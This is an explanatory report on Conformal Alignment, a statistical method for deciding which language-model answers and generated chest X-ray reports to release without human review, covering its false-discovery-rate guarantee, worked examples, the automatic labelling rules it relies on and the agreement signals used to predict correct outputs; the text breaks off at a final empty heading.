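# Zhimei Ren's conformal alignment experiments on question answering and radiology reports

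## How the method decides which outputs to release

Conformal Alignment is a statistical procedure for deciding which outputs of an AI model people can use without checking them first. When a model answers thousands of questions or drafts reports on thousands of X-rays, some outputs will be wrong, but checking each one by hand uses up the time the model should save. The procedure releases a subset of the outputs and leaves the rest for human review. It keeps the average share of wrong outputs in the released subset below a limit that the user sets.

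Yu Gui, Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren proposed the procedure in *Conformal Alignment* (2024) and tested it on trivia questions, reading-comprehension questions and machine-written chest X-ray reports. The method combines distribution-free inference with multiple hypothesis testing, both of which are listed among Ren's research interests on her Wharton page. In their NeurIPS 2024 slides, they cited the shortage of radiologists as motivation for the X-ray application.

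Gui and colleagues call an output "aligned" if it has a desired property, which the user chooses to suit the task. A trivia answer is aligned if it is close enough to the reference answer, and an X-ray report is aligned if it agrees with a radiologist's report on enough findings. This meaning is narrower than the one in AI safety, where alignment usually concerns whether a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and the method does not examine the model's goals.

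### Error rate and power

Suppose the model has produced $m$ new outputs and the method releases a set $S$ of them. Write $A_j = 1$ if output $j$ is aligned and $A_j = 0$ if it is not. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of released outputs that are not aligned:

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\#\{j \in S : A_j = 0\}}{\max(|S|, 1)}\right]$$

The user picks a target level $\alpha$, the highest FDR that he or she will accept. An empty release has no errors in it, so a method could meet any target by releasing nothing. A second quantity, power, therefore measures the expected share of all aligned outputs that the method releases:

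$$\text{Power} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\#\{j \in S : A_j = 1\}}{\max(\#\{j : A_j = 1\}, 1)}\right]$$

If 80 of 100 outputs are aligned and the method releases 50, of which 45 are aligned, then 10% of the released outputs are not aligned, and the method has released 56% of the aligned outputs (45 of 80). FDR is the average of the first percentage over repeated draws of the data, and power is the average of the second. Gui and colleagues treat the FDR limit as a hard constraint and seek as much power as it allows.

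### From reference data to a release

The user starts with reference data, which consists of prompts that already have a human answer or report. The model writes an output for each prompt, and a fixed scoring rule compares that output with the human reference and gives it an alignment score of 1 or 0. The user then randomly splits the scored cases into a training set and a calibration set.

The user fits a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, on the training set to estimate how likely an output is to be aligned. This estimate is the predicted alignment score, $\hat A$. The classifier's inputs are signals such as how much the large model's repeated answers to the same prompt agree. They don't include the human reference, because new prompts won't have one. The user does not need to retrain the large model.

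It would be simple to release every output with a predicted score above, say, 0.9, but nothing ensures that 90% of such outputs are really aligned. The calibration set supplies the missing evidence, because its outputs have both a predicted score and a true label. With $n$ calibration outputs, the method gives each new output $j$ a conformal p-value:

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration outputs } i : A_i = 0 \text{ and } \hat A_i \ge \hat A_j\}}{n + 1}$$

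The p-value is small when few wrong calibration outputs score as high as the new one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for testing many hypotheses at once, then determines which outputs to release. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no greater than $\alpha k/m$. The method releases the outputs up to that rank, or none if no rank qualifies.

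### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, six of 19 calibration outputs are wrong, with predicted scores of 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Five new outputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35. No wrong calibration output reaches 0.80, so the top three new outputs each get a p-value of 1/20. The new output at 0.60 gets 2/20 because one wrong output (0.70) scores higher, and the one at 0.35 gets 4/20 because three do.

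| Score of new output | Wrong calibration outputs scoring as high | p-value | Rank $k$ | Limit at α = 0.05 | Limit at α = 0.10 | Limit at α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

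At α = 0.05, every p-value exceeds its limit, so the method releases nothing. At α = 0.10, the third p-value, 0.05, is below its limit of 0.06, while the fourth and fifth exceed theirs, so the method releases the top three outputs. The first two are included even though their p-values exceed their limits of 0.02 and 0.04, because the method releases every output up to the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit. At α = 0.20, the fifth p-value equals its limit, so the method releases all five.

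The same rule has a more intuitive form as a cutoff on the predicted score. For any cutoff $t$, Gui and colleagues estimate the FDR of releasing everything at or above it:

$$\widehat{\text{FDR}}(t) = \frac{m}{n+1} \cdot \frac{1 + \#\{\text{wrong calibration outputs scoring} \ge t\}}{\#\{\text{new outputs scoring} \ge t\}}$$

The numerator counts wrong calibration outputs above the cutoff, with one added for safety, and the factor $m/(n+1)$ scales that count to the size of the new batch. In a follow-up, *ACS*, Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure as screening that starts at the lowest score, discards outputs one at a time, and stops as soon as the estimate falls to α or below. In the example, the estimate is 0.20 at a cutoff of 0.35, 0.125 at 0.60 and 0.083 at 0.80. Screening therefore releases the same three outputs at α = 0.10, and would release a fourth at α = 0.125.

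Whether the method releases an output also depends on the other outputs in its batch. If the other four new outputs had all scored below 0.10, the one at 0.95 would still have a p-value of 0.05, but the limit at α = 0.10 would be 0.02, so the method would withhold it. If it were the only output released, an error in it would make the whole release wrong, and 19 calibration outputs are too few to rule that out at the 10% level.

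### Why the error limit holds for any predictor

The main theorem in *Conformal Alignment* is that the FDR is at most α, for any α between 0 and 1, whatever the model, the predictor and the distribution of the data. It requires each new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the other new cases. Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Conf-Gen*). Independent draws from one source satisfy this requirement, and so do random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Calibrating on one hospital's X-rays and releasing reports at another may not satisfy it. The theorem also assumes that the predicted scores are bounded and have no ties, though adding a little random noise breaks any ties.

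The argument for one new output needs no more than a queue. Put the 19 calibration outputs and the new one in line, the wrong ones first, from highest predicted score to lowest, and the right ones behind them. Exchangeability makes the new output equally likely to stand in any of the 20 places. If it is wrong, its place is one plus the number of wrong calibration outputs that outscore it, which is exactly 20 times its p-value. For it to be wrong and also have a p-value of 0.05, it must stand first, and the chance of that is 1 in 20. In general,

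$$\mathbb{P}(p_j \le t \text{ and } A_j = 0) \le t$$

The predictor's scores determine how the outputs rank, but because the user fitted the predictor on separate data, the new output is as likely as any calibration output to hold a given rank. The same inequality would hold with a useless predictor, but the method would have less power, since wrong outputs would score as high as right ones.

To extend this to a batch, suppose the number of released outputs, $r$, were known in advance. The method would release output $j$ only if $p_j \le \alpha r/m$, so the chance that $j$ is both wrong and released would be at most $\alpha r/m$. Each wrong release adds $1/r$ to the share of released outputs that are wrong. One output therefore adds at most $\alpha/m$ on average, and all $m$ together add at most $\alpha$. In practice $r$ is not known in advance and depends on the same calibration data as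 the p-values. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) handled this dependence with a leave-one-out analysis, and Gui and colleagues take their proof from that paper.

These p-values are unusual because the inequality concerns the chance that an output is both wrong and high-scoring. An ordinary p-value of 0.05 would mean that 5% of wrong outputs score this high. In the example, comparing the top output with only the six wrong outputs would give it a p-value of 1/7, or about 0.14. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares new outputs only with the wrong calibration outputs, then loosens the Benjamini-Hochberg limit by the factor $(n+1)/(n_0+1)$, where $n_0$ is the number of wrong ones. The two changes cancel, so its rule releases the same outputs, apart from the effect of a random tie-breaking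 term.

### What the limit covers

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of released outputs that are wrong, averaged over many repetitions, so a single batch can exceed the target. For example, if one of three released outputs is wrong, that batch's share is a third, but such batches are rare enough to keep the average within a 10% target. The guarantee also requires the user to choose the data split, predictor and scoring before looking at the calibration and new data. Trying several options on those data and keeping the one that releases the most outputs would invalidate the proof. The 2025 follow-up relaxes this requirement with rules on what an analyst may look at and when.

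Work on selective prediction, in which a model either answers or abstains, often uses a slightly different measure, the expected number of wrong releases divided by the expected number of releases. Gui and colleagues point out that no method can control this ratio when every output is wrong, because any release then makes it 1. The FDR in that case is the probability of releasing anything, and the theorem keeps it below α. Users who care about a single deployment may prefer COIN, which *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes as controlling the error rate among accepted answers with high probability.

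### How it differs from answer sets and claim removal

Conformal Alignment is an application of conformalized selection, which Jin and Candès designed to shortlist job applicants and drug candidates. Ordinary conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. They needed a new method because this approach fails when people act only on selected cases. In their data on an HIV drug target, only 3% of the molecules were active. When they built prediction sets with 90% coverage and picked every molecule whose set contained only "active", about 80% of the picks were wrong. Even at 99% coverage, more than 35% were wrong. The sets contained the true label at the chosen rate across all molecules, but the errors were concentrated among the promising ones. Gui and colleagues applied the selection rule to text by labeling each output 1 if it is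 good and 0 if it is not, so that a classifier can predict the label.

An earlier method, *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), stays closer to prediction sets. It draws answers from the model one at a time, drops those that look poor or too similar to answers already kept, and stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The researchers tune the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence on calibration data so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. Every question gets a set, but the user still has to find an acceptable answer in it.

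Gui and colleagues reran the method that returns a set of answers on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, with the model LLaMA-2-13B-chat. More than 40% of the sets held four or more distinct answers, and for nearly 30% of the questions fewer than a fifth of the answers in the set were acceptable. Some sets were immediately usable. When asked what tennis players call losing two sets 6-0 (a double what?), the method returned only "bagel". For the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, it returned the correct "chicken ranch" along with "miss monas", "miss mona's" and "miss monas bordello". Those four entries amount to two answers, so the count of distinct answers somewhat overstates the choice a reader faces. The low share of acceptable answers is more damaging, because merging spellings doesn't make a wrong answer acceptable. Set size also depends on the coverage the user demands,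 and methods have since improved. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report better question-answering results than earlier conformal methods achieved.

Another alternative, from Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), is to split an answer into separate claims and delete the least certain ones until everything left is correct with a chosen probability. With GPT-4, this raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test of factual accuracy, and from 75% to 95% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, while keeping most of the claims. Gui and colleagues object that deletion makes answers vaguer. Their own method leaves every released output as the model wrote it, but it withholds a long report entirely even if only one sentence is at fault. Deletion carries a particular risk for X-ray reports because Mohri and Hashimoto count an output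 as correct if the reference implies everything in it. A report that leaves out a pneumonia can therefore pass, and an empty report always does. When Gui and colleagues label X-ray reports, they instead count a missing finding as a disagreement with the radiologist.

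## Labelling answers and reports as right or wrong

Gui and colleagues used two sets of questions and a set of chest X-rays that all come with human references, so a fixed rule could label every output without anyone reading it. The researchers treated those labels as the truth both when setting the method's cutoff for release and when counting its errors.

### The question-answering tests

The experiments used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 from CoQA. The TriviaQA prompt contained one solved example (in Scotland, a bothy is a house) and the question, with no supporting text, so the model had to answer from memory. The CoQA prompt contained a passage, some earlier questions about it with their answers, and a new question. The paper's main text swaps the two descriptions, calling TriviaQA conversational and CoQA closed-book, but the prompts in its appendix show the reverse.

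Two language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, answered the questions without further training. Both have about 13 billion parameters and are several generations behind current models. Each model wrote 20 answers per question. Gui and colleagues labelled the first answer right or wrong and used all 20 to measure how much the answers agreed. They sampled from each model's full distribution at temperature 1, so the labelled answer is a random draw. The model's most likely answer would probably have been right more often.

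### The rule for answers

An answer counts as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though other words may stand in between. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives precision, and dividing by the number of words in the reference gives recall. The usual version of the score, F1, combines the two:

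$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

One TriviaQA question asks what an orrery was a model of. The reference answer is "The Solar System", and LLaMA-2-13B-chat answered "Solar system". If capitals are ignored, the two answers share a two-word sequence, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. Gui and colleagues don't specify whether they used F1 or recall alone, but the answer passes with either.

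The table shows this answer with the paper's four other examples, all from the same model. The F1 scores are this report's own calculations from the texts. The cutoff for release was a predicted score of 0.388.

| Question (shortened) | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Label | Predicted score | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the Hastings and Herald aircraft | Handley-Page | de Havilland | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | No |
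| Number of "E" tiles in Scrabble | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.190 | No |
| Club where Sally Bowles works in *Cabaret* | KitKat | Kit Kat Klub | 0 | 0 | 0.505 | Yes |
| What an orrery was a model of | The Solar System | Solar system | 0.8 | 1 | 0.814 | Yes |
| Feargal Sharkey's band until 1983 | THE UNDERTONES | The Undertones | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | Yes |

The *Cabaret* answer is correct, since the club in the film is called the Kit Kat Klub. But "KitKat" is one word in the reference, so the two texts share no words and their overlap score is zero. The classifier gave the answer 0.505 and the method released it, which counted as an error. Labelling a correct answer as wrong makes the method look worse than it is. In the calibration set, it also makes the method more cautious, because it raises the p-value of every new answer that the classifier scores no higher than the mislabelled one.

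Length can cause the same mistake. Suppose the reference is "12" and the model answers "There are 12 E tiles in a Scrabble game". Recall alone would give this answer a perfect score, but it has nine words, so precision is 1/9 and F1 is 0.2. The correct answer is therefore labelled 0. With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes under F1 only if it has five words or fewer.

The rule can also pass wrong answers. If the model had named "The Beatles" as Feargal Sharkey's band, its answer would have shared "the" with the reference, giving an F1 of 0.5 if articles count as words. This second kind of mistake is more serious for users, because wrong answers get through without adding to the recorded error rate.

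### How well ROUGE-L agrees with people

The 0.3 threshold is a convention that Gui and colleagues took from earlier work. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) traces it to a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, and warns that the right threshold may vary by model and dataset and that the score can miss a correct answer worded differently from the reference, such as an acronym. *SAFER* (2025), a later method for limiting the risk of wrong answers, also uses 0.3 by default. It tests two other ways of judging answers as well, one of which uses a small language model to check whether the answer matches the reference.

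Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven automatic scoring rules with human labels on 450 answers, each read by four annotators. Rules that use a language model as the judge agreed best with people. The F1 version of ROUGE-L favoured short answers, and its agreement with the annotators changed sharply with the threshold. The best threshold depended on the task and on how wordy the answers were. ROUGE-L recall did better when an answer had to contain every word of the reference to count as right, but a model can score well on recall by listing several answers, one of which is right.

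Ilia and Aziz (2026) provide more direct evidence on TriviaQA in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*. They had a person judge answers to 100 TriviaQA questions from each of four small models, then measured how well automatic rules reproduced those judgements. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROUGE-L ranked in the middle group of rules with a threshold of 0.3 and in the best group, alongside language-model judges, with a threshold of 0.1. Length may explain the gap, because at 0.1 a correct answer can be up to 19 words long and still pass when the reference is one word. If so, the 0.3 rule errs mostly by rejecting good answers, which is less harmful than accepting bad ones. Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that only 14 of the 61 that relied on automatic judges had checked them against human judgements.

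A small check in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) gave more favourable results for ROUGE-L, suggesting that it is appropriate for short answers. One of the paper's authors compared pairs of answers without seeing their scores. The check used 50 pairs per dataset and left out pairs where the reader had no preference. It therefore tested whether ROUGE-L ranks a clearly better answer higher, and ROUGE-L could do that well even if 0.3 is a poor threshold for separating right answers from wrong ones.

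None of these studies relabelled the answers that Gui and colleagues used. The example answers in their paper are only a few words long, and the solved example in the TriviaQA prompt encourages brevity, so length is probably less of a problem there than with newer chat models that reply in sentences. For brief factual answers, the 0.3 rule seems a usable but noisy substitute for human judgement.

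### The X-ray reports

The third test used part of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of de-identified chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. Gui and colleagues built their own report-writing model by joining a Vision Transformer, which turns an image into numerical features, to the language model GPT-2, which turns those features into text. They fine-tuned it on 43,300 cases, which took about ten hours on one graphics processor, and kept the rest for the experiments. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, far below the resolution at which radiologists work. The model wrote ten reports per image, and they again labelled only the first.

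The researchers compared each generated report with the radiologist's using CheXbert, a program that labels each of 14 observations in a report as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned). They reduced these four labels to two, "positive" and "not positive", and counted a generated report as right if at least 12 of the 14 observations matched. Word overlap would be a poor guide here, since "no pneumothorax" and "large pneumothorax" share half their words.

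Allowing two mismatches is lenient, because most observations are absent in most patients and absent observations are easy to match. If a patient's only abnormality is a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), a generated report that calls the chest clear disagrees with the radiologist on two of the 14 observations, "pneumothorax" and "no finding". The other 12 match, so the report passes despite missing the pneumothorax. Reducing each observation to two statuses hides further differences, since "possible pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and no mention of pneumonia all become "not positive".

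Gui and colleagues illustrate the rule with two reports from a run in which the cutoff was 0.592. In the first case, the radiologist described a substantial increase in cloudy areas across both lungs, probably from fluid, and a heart of normal size. The generated report also described fluid in the lungs, but it described the heart as substantially enlarged and noted little overall change. Its label was 0. The classifier scored it 0.194, below the cutoff, so the method withheld it. The researchers identify the heart size as the error, but that error alone could still leave 13 of the 14 observations matching, so CheXbert must have found other differences too. The mistaken "little overall change" can't be one of them, because none of the observations covers change over time.

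In the second case, both reports described clear lungs, a normal heart outline, and no pneumothorax or fluid around the lungs. The label was 1, the predicted score was 0.875, and the method released the report. The radiologist had also noted mild wear in the spine, which the generated report left out. Few doctors would object to that omission. The rule counts mismatches without weighing their clinical importance, so it allows this omission just as it allows a missed pneumothorax.

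The paper acknowledges that CheXbert's score and a human evaluation can disagree, and suggests running the method with labels from human readers.

### What radiologists thought of generated reports

*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such disagreement can be. The researchers had MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical model, write ten reports for each of 293 patients in MIMIC-CXR. Two board-certified radiologists checked the reports for 97 of these patients, 970 in all, against the images. For each of 12 categories of finding, they recorded whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the report had it correct, incorrect or missing. A report was acceptable if it was correct on every relevant category, and 39.4% of the generated reports met this standard.

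The researchers then compared 14 automatic scores with these judgements. They averaged each score over a patient's ten reports and used rank correlation to check whether patients with higher scores also had more acceptable reports. Rank correlation is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Automatic score | Rank correlation with radiologists' judgement | 95% interval |
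|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

GREEN uses a language model to look for errors and gives weight to the clinically significant ones. BERTScore compares the meaning of words in context, and BLEU counts shared phrases. CheXbert F1 measures overlap between the positive findings in the two reports. The interval for CheXbert F1 includes zero, so the study found no sign that a higher score goes with better reports, and it did worse than BLEU, which uses no medical knowledge.

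Kontogeorgis and colleagues give two explanations. First, CheXbert compares a generated report with the original one, and the radiologists judged 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable by the same standard. If the first radiologist overlooked a finding that the model's report correctly includes, the comparison counts the model's report as wrong. Second, CheXbert gives every finding equal weight, so missing a pneumothorax counts the same as inventing a minor bone change.

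The study tested CheXbert F1 with two methods that return sets of reports, including the one by Quach and colleagues, but it did not test the 12-of-14 rule or Conformal Alignment. The two ways of using CheXbert can give opposite labels, because F1 doesn't count findings that are absent from both reports. In the pneumothorax example, the report of a clear chest passes the 12-of-14 rule but fails on F1, which is zero because the report shares no positive finding with the reference. A report that includes three of a patient's six positive findings and no false ones has an F1 of 0.67, well above the study's main threshold of 0.4, but it fails the 12-of-14 rule because it has at least three mismatches. The figure of −0.126 therefore can't be carried over to the experiments of Gui and colleagues. Both explanations still apply to their rule, since it relies on the same kind of reference report and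 also treats all findings alike.

The 97 cases also call for caution because they were the ones the radiologists completed in the time available, not a random sample, and all the reports came from one model. Wrong labels also did less harm to the set-producing methods than one might expect from the correlation. The researchers tuned these methods on CheXbert labels so that 70% of the sets would contain an acceptable report, then checked the sets against the radiologists' labels. One method reached 67% to 68% with about five reports per set. Quach and colleagues' method reached 75% to 76%, but only by keeping nearly all ten reports. Including one acceptable report among several is much easier than providing a single report that a doctor can use unchecked, so these results offer little reassurance about Conformal Alignment.

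### A graded error for reports

In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) replace the pass-or-fail label with a graded one. Jin also co-wrote *Conformal Alignment*, and the new method, SCoRE, reuses the same fine-tuned X-ray model. A mismatch on a finding that the radiologist marked positive adds 1 to a report's error, and any other mismatch adds ½. The report that calls the chest clear despite a pneumothorax has an error of 1.5, though it had no error under the old rule.

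After rescaling, each report $j$ has an unknown error $L_j$ between 0 and 1, and the aim is to keep the average error per released report below α. Counting wrong calibration outputs no longer works, so SCoRE gives each new report an e-value, $E_j$. This number is large when calibration reports that looked at least as safe had little error in total, and its construction ensures that $\mathbb{E}[L_j E_j] \le 1$. The method releases $r$ reports, each with an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha r)$, where $m$ is the size of the batch. For a released report it follows that

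$$\frac{L_j}{r} \le \frac{\alpha}{m} L_j E_j$$

The left side is the report's contribution to the average error of the release, and the right side averages at most $\alpha/m$. The total over the batch is therefore at most $\alpha$, as in the proof for *Conformal Alignment*. If the error can only be 0 or 1, the procedure reduces to the one in *Conformal Alignment*.

Bai and Jin drew 600 cases and used 100 of them to tune the signals. In each of 100 runs, they randomly divided the other 500 into 200 for training, 100 for calibration and 200 as new cases. The average error stayed within its target, and the method still released a useful number of reports. They also tried favouring reports that made more definite correct statements, which hardly changed the results.

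The graded error fixes one fault of the 12-of-14 rule by penalising a missed finding more than an invented one. It still depends on CheXbert and the original report, and it gives a pneumothorax the same weight as any other positive finding. It may also penalise differences of style, because the comparison keeps all four statuses. "No fracture" in one report and no mention of a fracture in the other appears to count as a mismatch worth ½. Three such mismatches would add as much error as the missed pneumothorax.

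### What the guarantee is worth to a reader

The theorem behind Conformal Alignment holds for any scoring rule, which also means that it can't detect a bad one. For any release, the share of outputs that an expert would call wrong is

$$\text{expert's error} = a - b + c$$

where $a$ is the share that the rule labels wrong, $b$ is the share that the rule labels wrong but the expert would accept, and $c$ is the share that the rule labels right but the expert would reject. The method limits only the average of $a$. Suppose it releases 100 reports at a target of 10%, and the rule labels ten of them wrong. If an expert would accept four of those ten but reject 12 of the other 90, the real error rate is 18%. The Kit Kat answer belongs to $b$ and the missed pneumothorax to $c$. Gui and colleagues did not measure either quantity.

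Researchers have measured the gap between automatic labels and expert judgement in another field, the translation of questions into database queries. The usual rule there counts a query as right if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database, but two different queries can return the same result by chance. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used such labels to calibrate a related method to return wrong answers to at most 10% of questions, counting refusals as harmless. When two experts judged the answers, the rates were 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. The experts also disagreed with a stricter automatic rule, accepting most of the answers it rejected and finding errors in some it passed.

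Radiologists could label the calibration reports against the images without any change to the procedure. The limit would then apply to their judgement of the reports, but they would have to spend time on each calibration case.

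## Which signals predicted a correct output

The number of outputs the method releases depends on how well the predictor's inputs indicate the labels. Gui and colleagues relied mainly on measures of agreement among the 20 answers or 10 reports sampled for each case. When a model answers the same question many times, its correct answers tend to repeat more often than its guesses.

### The measures

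One measure, self-evaluation or P(true), doesn't use agreement. The model receives the question and a proposed answer and has to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability it assigns to "A". The X-ray model could not provide this score, so the predictor for reports didn't use it.

Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between samples. With $m$ samples $s_1, \dots, s_m$, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) computes it over all pairs, then reverses the sign to get a measure of uncertainty:

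$$\text{LexSim} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{ROUGE-L}(s_i, s_j)$$

Two more measures compare meanings. They use a language-inference model, a small model that reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers go into the same group if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. The number of groups is the number of meanings. Semantic entropy also takes into account how probable each group is:

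$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the total probability that the large model assigns to the answers in group $c$. The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings.

The remaining nine measures come from Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, who treat the samples as points in a network and link each pair with a strength $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. They set the strength in three ways:

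- **Shared words (J):** the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Entailment (E):** the probability that one answer implies the other, averaged over the two directions.
- **Contradiction (C):** one minus the probability that the answers contradict each other, averaged in the same way.

Jaccard similarity ignores word order and gives "walking" and "on foot" a score of zero. The contradiction-based measure scores irrelevant answers as similar. When Lin and colleagues asked a model why the plague of Athens was so devastating, its answers included "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". These don't contradict each other, so this measure showed low uncertainty even though most of the answers were poor, while the entailment-based measure showed high uncertainty.

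From the link strengths, Lin and colleagues derive three measures. The degree of an answer, $d_j = \sum_i w_{ij}$, is the total strength of its links, including its link to itself. Dividing by $m$ gives the degree confidence:

$$\text{Deg}(s_j) = \frac{d_j}{m}$$

The second measure, EigV, is a continuous version of the number of meanings. If $W$ is the matrix of link strengths and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, the normalised graph Laplacian is $L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$. When every link is either 0 or 1 and the answers fall into separate groups, $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each group. With intermediate strengths, groups are no longer clear-cut, so EigV adds up how far each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ falls below 1:

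$$\text{EigV} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

Eccentricity, or Ecc, uses the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, which place similar answers close together. An answer's confidence is minus its distance from the average position:

$$\text{Ecc}(s_j) = -\lVert v_j - \bar v \rVert$$

### An example with four answers

Suppose a model answers the earlier tennis question four times, with "bagel" three times and "donut" once. Under Jaccard similarity, identical answers have strength 1 and different ones have strength 0:

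$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows add up to 3, 3, 3 and 1, so the degree confidence is 3/4 for each "bagel" and 1/4 for "donut". The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 1 and 1. EigV is therefore 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, the number of distinct answers.

| Measure | "bagel" | "donut" |
|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ecc (two eigenvectors) | −0.29 | −0.87 |
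| EigV | 2 | 2 |
| Number of meanings | 2 | 2 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The last row uses each answer's share of the sample instead of the model's probabilities. Only Deg and Ecc distinguish the two answers. The other four measures score the question as a whole, so "donut" gets the same score as "bagel". This matters because the labelled answer would be "donut" one time in four.

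Sampling answers takes much longer than comparing them. On the server Lin and colleagues used, generating 20 answers took 2 to 11 seconds per question, and running the language-inference model on every pair took about 0.8 seconds. Fewer samples may be enough for some uses. Lin and colleagues dropped the most uncertain answers first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all possible rejection rates. For LLaMA-2 on TriviaQA, this average was 89% with an entailment-based degree measure from three samples and 93% with 20 samples, compared with 76% when they dropped answers at random.

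### The choice of classifier

Gui and colleagues tried three standard classifiers. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the measures into a probability. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and XGBoost is another tree-based method. The false discovery rate stayed within its limit with all three, and the power curves were similar, so the main results use logistic regression. The more flexible classifiers probably offered little advantage because 12 of the 13 inputs measure agreement among the same set of samples.

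### Testing one signal at a time

Gui and colleagues tested how informative each measure was by training the logistic regression on that measure alone and then running the whole selection procedure. They used 2,000 reference cases from TriviaQA and averaged the results over 500 runs. Logistic regression with a single input can only keep or reverse the order of the outputs, so the test compares how well each measure ranks right answers above wrong ones.

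With OPT-13B, Deg and Ecc computed from shared words had the most power, and self-evaluation and the number of meanings had the least. When the target false discovery rate was low, the method released almost no outputs using the last two measures. The pattern was similar with LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The false discovery rate stayed within the target for every measure, as the theorem guarantees.

The number of meanings probably does badly because it is coarse. Nineteen answers of "bagels" and one of "donut" give a count of 2, as does an even split. Many questions also tie for the best count, 1. If 10% of the answers in that top group are wrong, no cutoff can reliably bring the error rate down to 5%, so the method has to withhold nearly everything.

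Gui and colleagues also computed Shapley values for the three classifiers on TriviaQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, and added XGBoost's own importance score. Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each input changes the prediction when added to different combinations of the others. The order varied, but Deg and EigV based on shared words were consistently among the most influential inputs, and the number of meanings had almost no effect. These results agree with the one-signal test but add only modest support, because they use the same labels and cover one model. Shapley values also split credit among overlapping inputs, so a low value doesn't prove that a measure would be useless alone.

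### The X-ray reports

Measures based on shared words again had the most power on the X-ray reports, also with 2,000 reference cases. Those based on language inference had slightly less. At low targets, using the number of meanings or contradiction-based Ecc often meant that no reports were released, and entailment-based Ecc was also fairly weak.

Gui and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language inference worked less well on radiology reports because they are longer and more complicated than trivia answers. This explanation is plausible for the number of meanings, since two reports count as equivalent only if each implies the other, and a single extra finding can prevent that. If nearly every sampled report forms its own group, the count is close to ten for every patient and does not help distinguish correct reports from incorrect ones.

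Word overlap may also have an advantage here because radiologists describe normal chests in stock phrases, such as "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax". Ten reports of a normal chest will therefore share many words. High overlap could identify X-rays that the model describes as normal, and those reports would usually pass the lenient 12-of-14 rule. Testing the measures separately on normal and abnormal X-rays would show whether this is the reason.

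### Trusting the model's own estimate

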